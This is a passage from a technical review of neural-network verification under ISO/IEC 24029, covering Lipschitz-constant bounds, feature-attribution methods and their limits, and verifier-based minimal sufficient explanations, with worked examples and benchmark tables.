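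**Bounds on the Jacobian.** The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs. Each entry combines weights with the slopes of the hidden units, as *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) explains. A tool can therefore bound the slopes and carry those bounds through the layers. In the example network, let s1 and s2 be the slopes of the hidden units. The derivatives of score A are s1 + s2 and s1 − s2. If each slope can range from 0 to 1, the derivatives have absolute values of at most 2 and 1, which gives K ≤ 3, compared with 4 from the layer product and a true value of 2. Within 0.2 of (1, 0), both units are always on, so the derivatives are 2 and 0 and the bound is exact.

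Fast-Lip, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published in 2018, uses this idea to bound a local Lipschitz constant of the margin. It first determines which units are always on, always off or undecided over a ball of inputs. Its companion method, Fast-Lin, bounds the outputs with linear functions, as CROWN does, without needing a Lipschitz constant.

**Semidefinite programming.** LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, tracks how changes in different hidden units are related. A ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so when its input changes by a, its output changes by an amount u between 0 and a. This means that u(a − u) ≥ 0. The method looks for a weighted sum of such inequalities that proves a bound on the change in the network's output. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, presents this search as a semidefinite program, an optimisation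 problem over matrices that solvers can handle efficiently at moderate size.

The function with the climb is small enough to show the proof. Both hidden units receive the same input change a, and their outputs change by u and v. The output then changes by 100·(u − v). For any values of a, u and v,

a² − (u − v)² = (a − u − v)² + 2u(a − u) + 2v(a − v)

The square on the right and the other two terms are never negative, so |u − v| ≤ |a| and K is at most 100. This bound is exact. LipSDP automatically searches for the weights of the inequalities, which are both 2 here.

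Splittgerber's ExLipBaB extends an earlier branch-and-bound method for computing exact Lipschitz constants from ReLU networks to other piecewise linear networks. Like many verifiers, it splits on hidden units, and it bounds the Jacobian on each part. Once every unit is fixed to one linear piece, the part has a single Jacobian, whose norm the program computes exactly. It discards any part whose upper bound is below a value already found elsewhere. If the user stops it early, it still returns valid upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant.

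Splittgerber compared the four approaches on small networks that predict numbers from tables of data. All the constants are global and Euclidean, and the first column lists the number of inputs, hidden units and outputs:

| ReLU network | Layer product | Jacobian bounds | LipSDP | Exact | Time for exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone: 9, 16, 16, 1 | 14.27 | 15.22 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
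| Wine quality: 11, 12, 12, 1 | 5.86 | 4.78 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Bike sharing: 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | 30,848 | 20,846 | 5,895 | 10,802 | 10.9 hours |

The LipSDP figure for bike sharing is below the true constant, so it cannot be an upper bound. It comes from the "network" variant of LipSDP, which also gave 1.30 for the wine network. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) mentions published counterexamples to this variant and avoids them by using one weight per hidden unit, as in the proof above. The wine figure of 1.84 comes from a variant that also uses one weight per hidden unit, but that variant did not converge on the bike-sharing network. The near-perfect abalone figure comes from the flawed "network" variant, so it is weak evidence for LipSDP's accuracy.

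Exact search becomes impractical as networks grow. With two hidden layers of 24 ReLU units instead of 12, the program had not finished the wine problem after 12 hours. Restricting the input region can make the search much faster. For a network of the same shape with GroupSort, an activation function that sorts its inputs within small groups, computing the global constant of 4.23 took about six minutes. Computing the constant of 3.32 on the box where each input lies between −0.1 and 0.1 took five seconds.

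### Larger networks

LipSDP's matrix grows with the depth of the network, so researchers have looked for ways to split it into smaller pieces. ECLipsE works through the network one layer at a time, and its memory use does not grow with depth, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the small optimisation problem at each layer with a formula. Syed and Hu show that this formula and the layer product both correspond to particular valid choices of LipSDP's weights, so neither can give a tighter bound than the best choice, which LipSDP searches for.

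Xu and Sivaranjani added local information about the slopes and tested the result on random networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 units. Standard LipSDP exceeded the one-hour limit on these networks, so they split each network into blocks of ten layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds. Their most accurate method took about as long on one processor core as the split version took on three. They describe LipSDP's complexity as exponential in depth, but Syed and Hu correctly note that it has polynomial-time guarantees, although the polynomial grows too quickly for large networks.

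On one random network with 40 layers, the local bound was more than ten million times smaller than the split LipSDP bound. In another test, with 30 layers of 128 units, the layer product was 3 × 10^10, while the gradient at the centre of the region had length 0.0015. The local bounds came close to that length once the region was small enough. These large ratios come from deep networks with random weights, where errors multiply across layers and the output can be almost flat. The 6.14-fold improvement in certified radius on the trained digit classifier is a better guide to practical value.

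### Why exact computation is hard

In a network with one hidden layer whose output is the sum of its n hidden units, the gradient at any point is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. Das and colleagues show that K is the length of the longest vector obtainable by summing any of the 2^n subsets of the n weight vectors.

The difficulty of computing the Lipschitz constant depends on the norm. If the distance between inputs is the sum of the absolute changes in their coordinates, the length to maximize is the largest absolute coordinate of the summed vectors. The maximum for each coordinate comes from adding either all its positive entries or all its negative ones, which takes very little time. With Euclidean distance, this shortcut fails because a vector that makes one coordinate of the sum larger can make another smaller. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra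 and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that deciding whether the Euclidean constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete even for these simple networks. Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman showed in 2018 that computing the constant is NP-hard for general ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

The Lipschitz constant is also hard to approximate. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) discusses networks with two hidden layers, for which it is NP-hard to approximate the constant within any fixed factor. Methods such as LipSDP always return a bound, but unless P = NP, no efficient method is guaranteed to return one within, say, a factor of 1,000 of the true constant for every such network.

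Having few inputs helps to a limited extent. A hidden layer of 100 units has 2^100 on-off patterns, but with two inputs at most 5,051 of them can occur, because 100 lines divide a plane into at most that many regions. With ten inputs the limit is about 2 × 10^13. Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, checking the regions one by one is essentially the best strategy in the worst case. Even with a single input, the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses the function ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each repeated application doubles the number of linear pieces, so ten applications produce 1,024 pieces from 20 hidden units.

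These results are for the worst case, and the search on the abalone network took only 21 seconds. The worst-case results explain why tools compute upper bounds rather than exact Lipschitz constants, and why a high upper bound alone does not show that a network is sensitive.

### Lipschitz constants in Parts 2 and 3 of the standard

Clause 6.1.1.2 of ISO/IEC 24029-2 lists Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN as verification methods for piecewise linear networks. Clause 5 does not define a Lipschitz property. An engineer can use a Lipschitz bound to prove a stability or sensitivity criterion, but a constant reported on its own does not meet clause 5.4, which requires a domain and thresholds. For example, if the Lipschitz constant K is at most 2 on a box of diameter 0.4, the output varies by at most 0.8 on that box, which is within a threshold of 1.

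In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC describe a statistical method that turns robustness evaluation into the estimation of a local Lipschitz constant and applies extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The draft cites a 2022 framework called SMART, but the description also fits CLEVER, a better-known method that Weng and colleagues published in 2018. CLEVER works in four steps:

1. Sample many inputs in a ball around x0, in batches, and compute the length of the margin's gradient at each.
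2. Keep the largest length from each batch.
3. Fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima, and take that limit as the estimate of K.
4. Divide the margin at x0 by the estimate.

The result is not a proof because the sample can miss the points where the gradient is largest. The sampled gradients give only a lower bound on K. The fitted distribution extrapolates beyond them, but it is based only on those gradients. If the estimate of K is too low, the radius can be too large, and the network may assign a different label to an input within it.

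Splittgerber's results show how large the error from sampling alone can be. Gradients at five million grid points gave a lower bound of 1.68 for the small wine network, close to the exact constant of 1.74. For the larger GroupSort network they gave 1.63, while the exact constant was 4.23. With 11 inputs, five million points allow only about four values per input. Even so, the lower bound of 1.68 shows without any exact search that LipSDP's figure of 1.30 is too low.

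ISO/IEC recommend using such methods to compare models, not to assess robustness in absolute terms, but even the comparison can be wrong. The function with the climb is steep on only 0.05 percent of the interval [−1, 1], so 1,000 random points all miss the climb about 61 percent of the time. When they do, every sampled slope is 0, and the function appears less sensitive than the line 0.5·x, although its Lipschitz constant is 200 times as large.

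## Relevance and attribution scores

ISO/IEC define relevance as the "ordered relative importance of an input's impact on the output". It compares the inputs with each other, whereas output variation and Lipschitz constants each give one number for all the inputs together. The closest counterpart in research is an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. Sorting the features by score produces an ordering.

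### Checking an order against an expected one

Under clause 5.5, an engineer measures each input's impact on an output, ranks the inputs, and checks the ranking against an order the developer requires. In one of ISO/IEC's examples, the most relevant pixels in a picture of a vehicle should lie on its wheels. In another, a network that predicts engine faults should respond to an overheating alarm. A program can do this check, or a person can judge whether the result is acceptable. ISO/IEC suggest turning human decisions into automated tests where possible.

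The clause calls for a method that can "separate the influence of each input" but does not choose one. It leaves at least five questions to the engineer:

- Is the output a score, a margin or a probability?
- What measures impact?
- What baseline, meaning which reference input, represents the absence of a feature?
- Does a strong negative influence rank at the top or at the bottom?
- How do scores at single inputs become a statement about a domain?

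Numalis, which develops the assessment platform Saimple, defines relevance more specifically than the standard does, as the positive or negative influence of each input. The standard's word "impact" does not specify whether the influence is positive or negative. The comparisons below rank by absolute value.

ISO/IEC concede that relevance, unlike stability and sensitivity, can cause debate among the experts who evaluate it. Two networks can have very different orderings that are both acceptable. ISO/IEC therefore recommend that a protocol for comparing networks include a way to resolve conflicts, such as a vote. A vote is not evidence about which ordering is right, and it may not produce a winner. If three experts rank networks P, Q and R in the orders PQR, QRP and RPQ, a majority prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P.

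### Five ways to score an input

Let f be the chosen output, x the input and b the baseline. The main candidates for the score r_i of feature i are:

- **Gradient:** r_i = ∂f/∂x_i, the slope of the output at x.
- **Gradient times input:** r_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.
- **Integrated gradients:** r_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (b + t(x − b)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1. This averages the slope along the straight line from b to x and multiplies it by the distance that feature i moves.
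- **Shapley value:** r_i = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)). The sum covers every set S of the other features, s is the size of S, and n is the number of features. The value v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the others take values from the baseline or from a data set. The formula adds features one at a time and averages feature i's effect over all possible orders.
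- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP):** R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / z_k) · R_k. The method starts with the output's value and passes it back through the layers. A unit k with relevance R_k shares it among the units j that feed it, in proportion to each one's contribution a_j·w_jk to its input z_k.

The gradient needs no baseline. Gradient times input and basic LRP implicitly use a baseline of zero, and they give identical scores on ReLU networks, according to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024).

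Suppose the developer expects x1 to matter more than x2 in the example network at (1, 0). Whether the network passes depends on the output and the method:

| Output and method | Scores of x1 and x2 | Expected order |
|---|---|---|
| Score A, gradient | 2 and 0 | Passes |
| Score B, gradient | 0 and 2 | Fails |
| Margin, gradient | 2 and −2 | Tie |
| Margin, gradient times input or LRP | 2 and 0 | Passes |
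| Margin, integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 2 and 0 | Passes |
| Margin, integrated gradients from (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | Fails |
| Margin, integrated gradients from (−1, 1) | 1.33 and 0.67 | Passes |
| Margin, Shapley values from (−1, 1) | 1 and 1 | Tie |

The network and the input are the same in every row. All three baselines have a margin of −1, so integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide a rise of 2 between the features. Going from the baseline (1, 1) to the input (1, 0) changes only x2, so x2 receives the whole rise. From (−1, 1), changing either feature alone leaves the margin at −1. The margin rises only when both change, so no measurement can separate their influences, and each method divides the rise by its own convention. Integrated gradients divide it according to the distance each feature moves, and Shapley values divide it equally.

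Gradient times input uses a baseline of zero, so if black is encoded as 0, every fully black pixel gets a score of 0, however steep the gradient. A network that recognises vehicles by their black tyres could therefore fail the standard's example test for wheels.

Koenen and Wright use simulated data to show the effect of the baseline. They trained a ReLU network on 2,000 records whose target was x1 + x2 + x3² + x4 plus noise, with x2 averaging 2. The gradient for x2 was close to 1 throughout. With a baseline of zero, x2 contributes about 2 on average, but with the average record as the baseline, its contributions centre on zero. Both results are correct, since the zero baseline gives x2's whole contribution and the average baseline gives how far that contribution departs from a typical record's.

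### From one input to a domain

All five methods produce scores for a single input, while Part 2 describes a relevance criterion as covering a domain. The draft of Part 3 is more cautious. It describes the analysis as "valid for one input at a time" and says that generalising it is difficult in high-dimensional domains because the interpretation can vary widely between inputs. It adds that people interpret the results subjectively, so generalising amplifies their bias.

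An engineer who still wants a statement about a domain must choose a rule for combining the scores. The result depends heavily on that rule for the function x1 + 200·ReLU(x2 − 0.99), used earlier to compare sensitivity measures, because its gradient is (1, 0) for 99 percent of inputs between 0 and 1 and (1, 200) for the rest.

| Requirement on the domain | Result |
|---|---|
| x1 ranks first at every input | Fails, for example at (0.5, 0.995) |
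| x1 ranks first at 95 percent of inputs | Passes, with 99 percent |
| x1 has the larger average gradient | Fails, with 1 against 2 |

For piecewise linear networks, the gradient offers a shortcut. Clause 6.1 mentions methods that turn such a network into an equivalent set of linear classifiers and interpret each one by its dominant features. The gradient is constant within each linear piece, so one calculation covers the whole piece. The example network has four pieces:

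| Hidden units that are on | Gradient of score A | Order |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | (2, 0) | x1 first |
| h1 only | (1, 1) | Tie |
| h2 only | (1, −1) | Tie |
| Neither | (0, 0) | Tie |

Larger networks have too many pieces to manage, but the gradient still changes only where a unit switches on or off. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses this to bound how much a gradient explanation can change between two inputs. The bound depends only on the weights and the number of switches along the path between the inputs, so training that keeps weights small also limits this change.

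Another approach is to compute scores over the whole region. *Don't Lie to Me!* (2022) argues that a gradient reflects the network only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood, and instead builds its attributions from verified bounds on the output over a region. A simple score of this kind is the largest change in the output when only one feature moves, which is the worst-case measure compared earlier with the Sobol indices. For score A near (1, 0), this measure ranks x1 first.

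### A relevance criterion that a verifier could prove

Suppose the engineer has chosen an output and an attribution method. Let r_i(x) be the score of pixel i in image x, and let O be the set of pixels on the object. A provable version of the wheels example is:

For every x in D, the k pixels with the largest absolute scores all lie in O.

The criterion holds exactly when, at every x in D, at least k pixels in O have larger absolute scores than every pixel outside O. A counterexample is an image in D with a background pixel among the top k, or tied with the last of them. To prove the criterion, a tool can bound every absolute score over D and look for k object pixels whose lower bounds exceed the upper bounds of all background pixels. This test is sound but incomplete, because different object pixels may have the highest scores in different parts of D. If the object moves within D, O must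 depend on x, so someone has to supply a formula for the object's location.

Clause 5.5 therefore corresponds only loosely to attribution. Its criterion becomes a definite query once the engineer has fixed the output, the attribution method, the baseline, the treatment of signs and ties, and the rule for the domain. If the scores are gradients, the query concerns the network's derivatives instead of its outputs, so the verification tool needs bounds on the Jacobian.

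The example network is small enough for a proof by hand. The gradient of score A must be larger for x1 than for x2 whenever each input moves by at most ε from (1, 0). Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are at least 1 − 2ε, so for ε below 0.5 both hidden units stay on and the gradient is always (2, 0). At ε = 0.6, the point (0.4, 0.6) is a counterexample, since only h1 is on there and the gradient is the same for both inputs.

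The label, however, stays constant only for ε below 0.25, so at ε = 0.3 the order holds everywhere but the label changes. Conversely, when each input moves by up to 0.1 around (0.5, −0.5), the label is always A, but x1 ranks first in one part of the square and ties with x2 in another. Proving relevance therefore does not prove stability, or vice versa. This counts against the draft of Part 3, which describes relevance analysis as a way to measure how far a system stays robust when its input varies.

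### Certified attributions

In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) bound the gradient over a whole region. They pass intervals forwards through the network to bound its units, then backwards to bound the derivatives of the loss (a measure of prediction error) or of another function of the output. The resulting box contains every gradient explanation possible in the region. The calculation takes about as long as four ordinary runs of the network and, like interval arithmetic on outputs, is sound but not complete. They also penalise wide boxes during training, which pushes the network towards behaving linearly around each training example.

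They tested the method on six data sets, including financial records, handwritten digits and medical images. For a digit classifier with two layers of 128 units, they checked whether any input could move the explanation into a corner of the image. They represented the corners by 20 target patterns, each a 5-by-5 block of pixels. For the specially trained network, they proved that no input in the entire domain, where each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, brings the explanation close enough to any target to count as a successful attack. This is a global property of images, a kind of property that the standard treats as hard to specify.

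The proof excludes some bad explanations but does not show that the explanation lies on the digit. Training for certification also reduced accuracy, by about 2 percentage points for every 0.01 added to the training radius. On the medical images, only networks trained this way received meaningful certificates, and they lost 3 to 5 percent in accuracy. A deeper problem is that the more linear a network is, the less its gradient depends on the input. A fully linear score has the same top-ranked pixels for every image, so it would fail the wheels criterion if the vehicle moved to another part of the picture.

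Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, come closer to the standard's example because they certify the rank of individual pixels. Their method works with any attribution method:

1. Add random noise to the image many times and compute an attribution for each copy.
2. In each copy, mark the top K percent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
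3. Certify a pixel if a statistical test shows that it would get the same mark in more than 75 percent of noisy copies. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified marks stay the same for any change to the image within a Euclidean distance of 0.10. This guarantee holds with 99.9 percent confidence and applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original attribution, so it is weaker than a proof in the standard's sense. The radius is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by one grey level moves the image a distance of about 1.5, or 15 times the radius.

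Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers, using 100 photographs. At the level of input pixels, almost no pixels were certified for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Many more were certified for LRP and for RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes. They also built collages of four photographs of different classes and measured what share of the certified top pixels fell in the correct quarter. With K at 10 percent, nearly all of them did for LRP, RISE and a simpler covering method.

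A ranking could be stable without being meaningful. When applied to the last spatial layer instead of the pixels, the gradient had one of the highest certification rates, but its top pixels fell in the correct quarter only about as often as expected by chance. The gradient at that layer formed nearly the same grid pattern for every image.

In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) instead compute provably exact Shapley values at one input. The formula covers every subset of features, so 64 features involve about 10^19 cases. Their program splits the subsets into groups and uses a neural network verifier to bound a feature's contribution within each group. For a digit image divided into 64 patches, it found the exact values in 34 seconds because the output was constant across many groups. On tabular data, it found exact values for up to 25 features and useful bounds for up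 to 60, but it failed on three data sets with fewer than 60. These results have no sampling error, but they still depend on the choice of baseline and do not extend to neighbouring inputs.

### How much attribution methods disagree

The problem in the example network also appears in surveys of practice and in measurements on trained networks. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), LIME (which fits a simple model near the input) and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling).

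- **Criminal records, 7 features:** 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, so their orderings partly reversed each other.
- **News articles:** for most pairs, fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words had the same rank under both methods.
- **Photographs:** the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when each pixel was a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored larger patches, had a correlation of 0.90.

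Much of this disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that this happens whenever methods differ in their value function, baseline, path or distribution of changes, and that comparing them is then uninformative. The results for a set of brain scan networks in *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) fit this pattern. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had correlations of at least 0.96, while the plain gradient and integrated gradients had correlations as low as −0.35. However, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found no pair of methods that consistently disagreed strongly across all its tasks and measures.

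These findings also weaken the case for a vote. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations, participants relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing what to do in 86 percent of responses. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. The standard's vote concerns conflicting results for networks, not methods, but experts who judge networks through different methods would bring the same kind of preferences to the vote. They could at least agree on one method and baseline before seeing any results.

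### Does relevance show that a network works "for the correct reasons"?

ISO/IEC recommend relevance for tasks that a human can also do, arguing that people can understand and verify the justification for an output in such tasks. If relevance shows that the network performs well "for the correct reasons", its robustness is "justified and not just asserted". The weak step is inferring from a high score for the wheels that the network relies on them. If it does, the output should at least change when the wheels change.

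Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can fail for a large class of methods. The class has two defining properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output on the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

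Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. The theorem concerns a user who uses such a score to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds when the feature changes slightly. If the possible networks include enough piecewise linear functions, and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood, no decision rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The worst-case rates of correct answers for the two descriptions add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

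The reason is visible with one feature. Take x = 2 and a baseline of 0, and compare three functions:

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 2 | Slope at 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5·x | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Because of completeness, the attribution score is 1 in every row, although a small increase in x leaves the first output unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third. A feature can also have an attribution score of 0 even though a small change in it changes the output. In the example network, integrated gradients from (0, 0) give both features an attribution score of 0 for score B at (1, 0), but B rises by 0.2 when x2 rises by 0.1.

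Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave better than these worst cases. They used eight data sets, with ten networks for each and 20 test inputs per network, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. Integrated gradients and Shapley values did about as well as guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding the features to which the output was sensitive. The plain gradient, which is not complete, could do better on simple tabular data. On images, every method they tested was comparable to guessing.

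The image result is less damaging to the standard than it looks, because Bilodeau and colleagues scored single pixels and a wheel covers many. However, the theorem also applies to groups of features, so grouping pixels does not restore a guarantee. They also prove that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, but replacing a wheel with background is not a small change.

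A second impossibility result concerns comparisons between networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, and a stable one stays the same across equally good models. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data. The models 2·x1 and 2·x2 then make identical predictions, but a faithful ranking puts x1 first for the first model and x2 first for the second. This explains why two acceptable networks can have very different orderings, as the standard concedes. The experts may disagree even though neither ordering is mistaken. An engineer can still rank the features of one fixed network, but a retrained network may not match the expected order even if it is just as accurate.

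The best defence of relevance is that a ranking can still expose gross errors. Wicker and colleagues biased the training labels in financial data to favour one group, then measured how much of the gradient fell on the sensitive attribute. Explanations from networks with certified training revealed the bias much more readily than those from other networks. They recommend this check as a supplement to a full fairness evaluation. They had planted the bias and so knew which attribute to watch, an advantage that real audits lack.

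Even a rough check of where attribution falls needs to be compared with chance. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) measures the share of attribution inside an object's outline. A random map scores 0.18 on this measure because objects fill 18 percent of the average image. A developer who accepts any ranking with a fifth of its weight on the vehicle would therefore accept rankings that score close to chance.

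If an attribution method ranks pixels on a watermark highest, an engineer can check this suspicious result by altering the watermark and running the network again. A changed label confirms the error even if the attribution method is unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend querying the model directly. A reassuring ranking can't be confirmed as quickly, because the background could still change the label in some untested image. Ruling that out requires a proof about outputs, such as a sufficient explanation, in which fixing a set of pixels guarantees the label whatever the other pixels contain.

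## Relevance and provable explanations

A proof that a picture's background cannot change its label must cover every background in a stated domain. Research on logic-based explanations builds on such proofs. In that research, an input is either relevant or not, and it is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the label. ISO/IEC 24029-2 instead uses "relevance" for an ordering.

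### Sufficient explanations and relevant features

The definitions below use an input x0, a region D around it and a set S of features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses the same definitions, except that it lets the free features take any value. Work on neural networks usually limits each free feature to a distance ε from its value in x0.

- **Sufficient explanation:** every input in D that agrees with x0 on the features in S gets the same label as x0.
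- **Minimal explanation:** S is sufficient, and removing any one feature from S breaks the guarantee.
- **Relevant feature:** it belongs to at least one minimal explanation. A feature that belongs to none is irrelevant.
- **Necessary feature:** it belongs to every minimal explanation.

The set of all features is always sufficient, because fixing them all leaves only x0. A minimal explanation is not always the smallest. *FAME* includes an example in which {x2, x3} and {x1} are both minimal.

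A set of features S is sufficient if and only if the label is constant on the part of D where those features keep their values. Sufficiency is therefore equivalent to a stability criterion on that smaller domain.

The example network predicts class A when x1 − x2 exceeds 0.5. Start at (1, 0) and let each free input move by up to 0.4:

| Inputs held fixed | Lowest x1 − x2 | Is the label always A? |
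|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| x2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.2 | No, for example at (0.6, 0.4) |

The minimal explanations are {x1} and {x2}. Both inputs are relevant, but neither is necessary, and the definitions do not rank them.

The result depends on the radius. Below 0.25, the label stays constant even if neither input is held fixed, so the empty set is sufficient and neither input is relevant. From 0.5 upwards, both inputs must be held fixed, so both are necessary. The two inputs have the same status whenever they share a radius, but not if x1 may move by 0.6 and x2 by 0.4. Holding x1 fixed is then sufficient and holding x2 fixed is not, so x1 is necessary and x2 is irrelevant. Rescaling one input can therefore change which inputs are relevant.

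One query is enough to decide whether a feature is necessary. It checks whether the label can change when only that feature varies. If the label can change, the feature is necessary because no set without it is sufficient. Otherwise, the other features form a sufficient set, which contains a minimal explanation without the feature. Relevance is much harder to decide because a feature might appear only in a minimal explanation that nobody has found yet. According to *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), deciding relevance is in general complete for a complexity class that researchers believe to be harder than NP.

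### How a verifier finds a minimal explanation

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, turn an ordinary verifier into a search for minimal explanations:

1. Begin with every feature fixed at its value in x0.
2. Free the next feature, along with all those already free, and ask a robustness query: is the label constant on the resulting region?
3. If the verifier returns a proof, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
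4. After one pass through the features, return the ones that are still fixed.

The last successful query proved that the result is sufficient. With a complete verifier, the result is also minimal, because each fixed feature has a counterexample from when the search tested freeing it. Later steps only free more features, so that counterexample would still be in the region if the feature were freed from the final result. One pass is therefore enough.

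For regression, Wu and colleagues require the output to stay within a tolerance of its original value, which is the reference formula for stability. They applied this requirement to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. The explanations included the centre line and also an apparently empty area at the bottom of the image, because the network has to detect where the line is absent.

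On the example network with a radius of 0.4, the outcome depends on the order of the features and on the verifier:

| Verifier | x1 tried first | x2 tried first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Holds x2 | Holds x1 |
| Plain interval arithmetic | Holds both | Holds both |

When only x1 is free, interval arithmetic gives the same overlapping score ranges as when both inputs move by 0.2. It therefore cannot prove that the label is constant, and the search fixes x1 again. The same happens with x2. The returned set is still sufficient, but twice as large as necessary.

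Wu and colleagues measured both effects on handwritten digits, using a network with only 20 hidden units and letting each of the 784 pixels change by 5 percent of its range:

| Order of freeing | Complete verifier | Incomplete verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive pixels first | 181 pixels, 175 seconds | 331 pixels, 106 seconds |
| Random | 294 pixels, 157 seconds | 467 pixels, 100 seconds |

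The first order came from changing one pixel at a time and measuring the effect on the network's confidence. This simple attribution score is used only to guide the search, so a poor score makes the explanation larger but cannot make it false. *FAME* notes that the approach is circular, since choosing a good order requires knowing in advance which features matter.

These explanations require one query per pixel, and each query is NP-complete, so they take minutes to compute, while sampling methods often take seconds. However, the sets that sampling finds are rarely sufficient. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked two sampling methods, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three collections. At best, 25 percent of the explanations were sufficient, and SIS produced no sufficient explanations for small colour photographs.

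### Larger networks

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each query needs by merging hidden units that behave alike. The smaller network returns ranges that enclose the original outputs, so a set that is sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If a query fails, the program tests the counterexample on the original network. If the original keeps its label there, the program splits some merged units and tries again. The method cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, its sufficient sets contained 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the standard search.

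FAME instead frees many features at once. It uses CROWN's linear bounds to calculate how much each feature could reduce the lead of the winning class, and frees a batch only if the reductions add up to no more than the lead. Testing features separately and freeing all that pass would be unsound. In the example network, each input passes alone, but the label can change when both are free. At (1, 0) the lead is 1, and each input can reduce it by 0.8 when it moves by 0.4. FAME can free either input but not both, since 1.6 exceeds 1.

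These sums are exact in a network that adds up a separate function of each feature, the type studied in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026). With two classes, freeing the features with the smallest reductions first then gives the smallest explanation. In other networks the bounds may be loose, and *FAME* recomputes them after each batch. An optional last step runs VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX that tests groups of features by repeated halving. The table gives averages for three of the four small networks tested:

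| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |

FAME's sets can be smaller than the minimal sets from VeriX+ because the two searches free features in different orders and reach different explanations. The last row is an exception to the paper's statement that its explanations are consistently smaller.

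On a deeper network for small colour photographs, with five convolutional layers, the exact method ran out of time or memory. FAME's batches freed 476 of 1,024 pixels on average, in about 32 minutes per image. The paper reports only 241 free pixels for the full procedure, which is odd because the extra steps should free more pixels. By either figure, the explanation covers more than half the image.

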